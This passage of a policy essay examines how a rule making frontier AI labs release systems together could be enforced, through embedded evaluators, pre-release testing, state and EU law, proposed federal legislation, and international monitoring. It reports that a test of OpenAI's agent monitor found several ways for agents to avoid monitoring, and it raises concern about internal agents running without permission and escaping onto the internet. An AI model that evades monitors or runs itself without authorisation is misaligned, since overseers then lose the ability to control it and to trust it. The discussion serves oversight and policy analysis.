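Under the accord, Ash's auditor would report to Ash's own directors. Birch would not learn whether Ash had a finished system or was using it for research, so Birch would have no basis for trusting Ash's promise to wait. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could produce a shared capability test, although competition law would make it risky to discuss launch dates there.

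### Inspectors inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could at least see internal deployment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has. It also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

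Two METR reviews show what extra access adds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let them see only the company's internal risk report and gave Anthropic a veto over publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

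For the second review, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but said Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

An enforcer would similarly have to judge whether a system has passed a set level of capability. A release rule needs a yes or a no, but even with deep access, METR could only answer "plausible". It published that answer on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question, which is longer than Ash's entire 92-day wait for Cedar. A permanent team could probably work faster than one that had only just been given access.

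Access can also reveal simpler failures. In October METR published results from a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

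Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic. These are good reasons not to make METR the enforcer now, but they don't make its findings wrong. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

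A developer can also choose what to show evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators tested the internal models that participating companies shared with them. Those tests were enough to raise concern that AI agents inside the companies might be able to start running without permission, but similar tests would not have shown that Ash had no other finished system.

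Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers but still sometimes fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review blamed the supervisors for not pressing the bank hard enough.

### Vetting before release

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that Trump's executive order on AI should require tests for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and in August the White House was planning to vet them before wide release. Neither idea had become a legal requirement by the end of November, when Amodei was still asking Congress to make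 testing mandatory.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in 2024. The government can also ask a company to wait, as it did in June, when OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a request works only while the company wants to stay on good terms with the government.

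Shared review might unintentionally make release dates coincide, depending on how the reviewer organises the work. Suppose every review takes 60 days and the reviewer can handle several systems at once. Ash applies on 1 March and gets an answer on 30 April. Birch gets its answer on 31 May and Cedar on 31 July. All three launch 60 days later than they would have without review, with the same gaps between them. If the reviewer can test only one system at a time, Birch has to wait until 29 June and Cedar until 28 August, so the gap between Ash and Birch grows from one month to two.

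The release dates coincide only if the reviewer announces decisions in batches. With announcements at the end of each quarter, Ash and Birch could both launch on 30 June, and Cedar on 30 September. This is a common-date rule in practice, and it has the same drawback that a lab that misses a batch by a day has to wait three months for the next one.

A financial regulator has approved competing products at the same time. The first American fund based on bitcoin futures launched in October 2021, three days before its nearest rival, and attracted about $1 billion in two days. When the Securities and Exchange Commission approved funds that hold bitcoin itself in January 2024, it approved 11 on the same day, although their applications had different deadlines. Its chair, Gary Gensler, said that completing the reviews together would help create a level playing field. The Commission could do this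 because the funds could not trade without its approval and were nearly identical, so it did not have to judge whether one was strong enough to restrain another.

### Laws already in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety policies and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. The internal-use summaries would help whoever enforced a release rule, but the companies write them, and California cannot use them to order a company to delay a release.

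New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

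The European Union has more power. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and in August 2026 it gained the power to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the nearest thing to a power to hold back a frontier system. But the Commission can use this power only in response to a problem with the model or the developer's compliance, so it could not block Ash's system merely because Cedar's was unfinished.

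Even the EU's reporting duties have proved uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the duty to report serious incidents depends on how regulators read one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. An enforcer that relied on companies to report their own breaches of a release rule would have the same difficulty.

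### The law that Amodei proposes

In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model, and the government could block any release or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk.

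*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls this close to a licence to train. It would give an agency most of the powers a release rule needs. The agency could inspect Ash's system in March, before anyone sold it, and could stop Ash from using it. But Amodei wants the agency to block a model when its safeguards have not kept up with its capability. If Ash's safeguards were good enough in March, the agency would have no reason to hold the system until June.

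The speed limit is more flexible. Amodei suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If the law allowed the agency to consider competitors' progress, it could extend Ash's wait until Cedar had a comparable system.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much such measures would slow AI progress. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A permanent 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, while Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining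 its next model would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that controlling what a lab does with its finished system matters more than controlling when it starts the next one.

An earlier proposal would stop Ash from turning most of its idle chips to research while it waits to sell its system. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. If Ash had 100,000 chips, it would have to use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety work, leaving 5,000 for secret research. Auditors would mostly have to check how Ash used its chips, which is easier than judging how dangerous its research was. Ash could still sell older models during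 the wait, though it might have to cut prices to attract enough customers to use 70,000 chips.

Congress may take up some of these ideas in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and are preparing broad AI legislation, according to Parekh, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His administration has tried to limit state AI laws, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order against them among his achievements.

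Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A floor makes sense for safety tests, because a company can pass both a federal test and a harder Californian one. It works badly for a rule that sets a minimum number of systems to be released together. If federal law required three systems and California required four, the labs would have to wait for a fourth system or launch everywhere except California, where most of them are based. A federal release rule would probably need to override state rules on timing, even if it left other state rules in place.

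### Enforcement between states

No American agency can order a Chinese company to wait. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If Ash's system escaped onto the internet, American officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the hotline would not let either side check the other's models, or require either side to delay releasing one.

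*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way for states to stop each other without an agreement. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the rival's project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and in the extreme case bomb a data centre. If every state expects this response, the threat should deter them all from making a bid.

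MAIM is a form of balancing, but it targets training and internal deployment, which a release date does not control. It could not enforce a release date, because no government would attack a data centre over an assistant released two months early. It also would not keep several American companies level with one another.

Critics doubt that states could see enough to make it work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that a state might miss a real bid for dominance or attack because of a false alarm. Suppose a real bid happens in one quarter out of 50. Spies detect 90% of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other quarters. The chance that an alarm is real is then

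0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and each could lead to an attack on another country's data centres. Other critics point out that a state can copy its model weights to several sites, so destroying one data centre may only delay the project. Supporters reply that even a moderate risk of sabotage could discourage a bid. That may be true, but states under that threat would have a strong reason to hide their projects.

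Joint monitoring would replace some of the spying with agreed inspections. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method. Advanced chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a record of its data and training steps, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the training to check that it produced the same fingerprint. Inspectors could then detect a large secret training run without reading everything on the developer's computers. The same records could help show whether Cedar had started from Ash's weights, which ordinary tests of the finished system might miss. The method requires a reliable register of who owns the chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to such inspections.

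The AI Futures Project would go further than Amodei. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Although this is a plan for pacing AI development, a joint release that included China would need much of the same inspection system.

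Chip exports give the United States some leverage. It could offer a Chinese developer more chips in exchange for accepting inspections and agreeing to wait, and cut off supplies if the developer broke the agreement. Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would also help a joint inspector. But export controls slow Chinese developers, so American labs would have to wait longer for a Chinese system to qualify for joint release. The controls also give China a reason to make more of its own chips, and American leverage shrinks as China does so.

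### Developers outside the rule

Suppose a Chinese developer, Elm, is not bound by the rule and publishes the weights of a system as good as Ash's on 15 May. Ash and Birch have finished systems but can't sell them until Cedar is ready on 1 June. An American enforcer could ban companies from hosting Elm's system, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

The rule could allow everyone to release as soon as an outside system passed the threshold. That would stop Elm from taking the market, but Elm would then decide the American release date. The enforcer could instead count Elm's system towards the minimum, but would then need to test whether Elm had distilled an American model, probably without access to Elm's training records.

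A joint release might also slow Elm down. Lifland and colleagues note that if American companies slowed their research, the models Chinese companies could distil and steal would be less capable. Holding back a finished system would have part of this effect, because Elm could not buy access to Ash's system and train on its answers, though it could still steal the weights.

American developers of open-weight models are easier to penalize because they have offices, staff and money in the country. But a fine after publication would not remove the copies of the weights that people had already downloaded, so the enforcer would have to test these systems before release. If Ash launched a service too early, the enforcer could order Ash to switch it off.

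The table compares what each mechanism could do as things stood in early December 2026, or as its supporters had proposed it.

| Mechanism | Which systems qualify | Capability and independence | Release date | Internal use | Penalty | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No common test | Company's own auditors | No | Company's own checks | None | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Can examine both | No | Yes, where admitted | None | No |
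| Voluntary government tests | No | Mainly capability | By request | What companies share | None | No |
| California and New York laws | Computing power and revenue | Company reports | No | Company summaries | Fines up to $1 million or $3 million | If they operate there |
| EU AI Act | Computing power or official decision | Can examine models | Can block for risk | Some access | Fines up to 3% of turnover | If they sell in the EU |
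| Amodei's proposed law | An agency would decide | Mandatory tests | Could block for risk | Yes | Could stop training or release | No |
| MAIM | No common test | Spying | No | Spying | Sabotage | Other states |

### Whether the enforcer becomes the dominant power

A body that could do all six tasks would know every lab's secrets and control when each could sell. It could put a favoured lab ahead of the rest by approving its system and delaying the others. Under a minimum-number rule, it could delay Ash without rejecting it. If three systems were required and only three existed, rejecting Cedar would hold up both Ash and Birch.

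In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. An administration with a release office could have pressured the company more quietly by delaying the tests its models needed to pass before release.

Government access to the waiting systems could be worse. If officials could use Ash's system from March while the public waited until June, one government would have the strongest AI to itself for three months. That is close to the exclusive access that makes an AI-assisted coup possible. The law could forbid government use beyond testing and require the systems to stay on the labs' own computers, but a president who wanted to break the law would also control many of the people meant to enforce it.

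One reply is that a veto is less dangerous than a superior AI. An office that can only delay a launch, and has no independent access to the system, can't use it to hack other countries or replace soldiers. Another reply is that the work could be divided. Several outside groups could test each system, a separate body could set the date from their results, and a court could impose penalties. A corrupt official would then need help from people in other institutions. Dividing the work would cause delay, though, and each additional tester would give spies another place to steal Ash's weights.

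Precise rules would also limit abuse. Lifland and colleagues prefer risk-based regulation in principle, but warn that it is less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence" because judging risk is subjective. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models. Lifland doubts that this can remove contested judgements given the current state of the science, but would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. A deadline would help prevent abuse of a release rule. If systems were approved automatically after 30 days without a decision, the office could not delay a lab by doing nothing, but an overworked office would approve some systems that it had not tested properly.

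These safeguards seem adequate against an ordinary agency that is slow or has favourites, but they are much weaker against a government that intends to seize power.

### One rule from application to penalty

Suppose Congress creates a release office and a minimum-number rule. Under the rule, a system that scores 170 or more on a private capability test needs the office's permission to launch, and the office gives permission once three independent systems have qualified.

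Ash applies on 1 March. It could have avoided the rule by selling a weaker version that scores 169. Even when Ash submits the full system, the score can be wrong. If the system's true level is 172 and the test has a typical error of 2 points, there is a 16% chance that it scores below 170 and Ash can sell it immediately. If Cedar's system has a true level of 168, it also has a 16% chance of qualifying. That chance rises to about 40% if Cedar can take the test three times and the errors are independent. The office should therefore limit retakes and average the results. Otherwise, Ash may wait three months for a rival that is too weak to restrain it.

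Birch qualifies in April. Cedar applies on 1 June and passes the capability test, and the office then checks whether Cedar's system is independent. Ash's system fails on 50 of 1,000 private tasks, and Cedar's system catches 25 of those errors. Cedar does not count because this 50% catch rate is below the required 70%, even allowing for a margin of error of about 14 points.

The next system is Dogwood's, due on 1 December. If Ash and Birch each lose $500 million in sales a month, waiting another six months will cost them $6 billion in total. Ash, Birch, Cedar and many customers would all press the office to accept Cedar's system. The office could lower the standard to 50%, but the launch would then include two systems that share many faults. Congress could instead set a maximum wait of 120 days, which would let Ash release its system on 29 June, with only two systems qualified. A maximum wait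 would make the policy easier to tolerate, but the rule could no longer guarantee the minimum number of systems.

Meanwhile the office has to see what Ash is doing internally. If the law lets Ash use its system for safety and security work but not to make better models, inspectors could check a random sample of its agents' records. If one task in 1,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. But an agent that improves a training program for safety research may also be improving the next model, and inspectors might recognise only one violation in ten. They would then need a sample of 30,000 for the same chance of recognising one, and the records would have to be complete. OpenAI's unmonitored training runs show that a company can lack complete records even for its own use.

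If Ash launched on 1 March without permission, the office would know at once. Three months of early sales would be worth $1.5 billion to Ash, and a Californian fine of $1 million would be less than 0.1% of that. The maximum European fine, 3% of annual revenue, would equal the gain if Ash's revenue were $50 billion, so Ash would break even. The office would need larger fines or the power to order Ash to stop selling.

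Ash would challenge the order in court. If a judge suspended the order during the case, and the case took more than three months, Cedar would be ready before the order had delayed Ash at all. Congress could keep the order in force during an appeal, but then Ash would lose months of sales if the office had made a mistake, even if Ash eventually won. And if Ash kept its system off the market and used it to build a successor, the office would have to prove a breach from the internal records before it could punish Ash.
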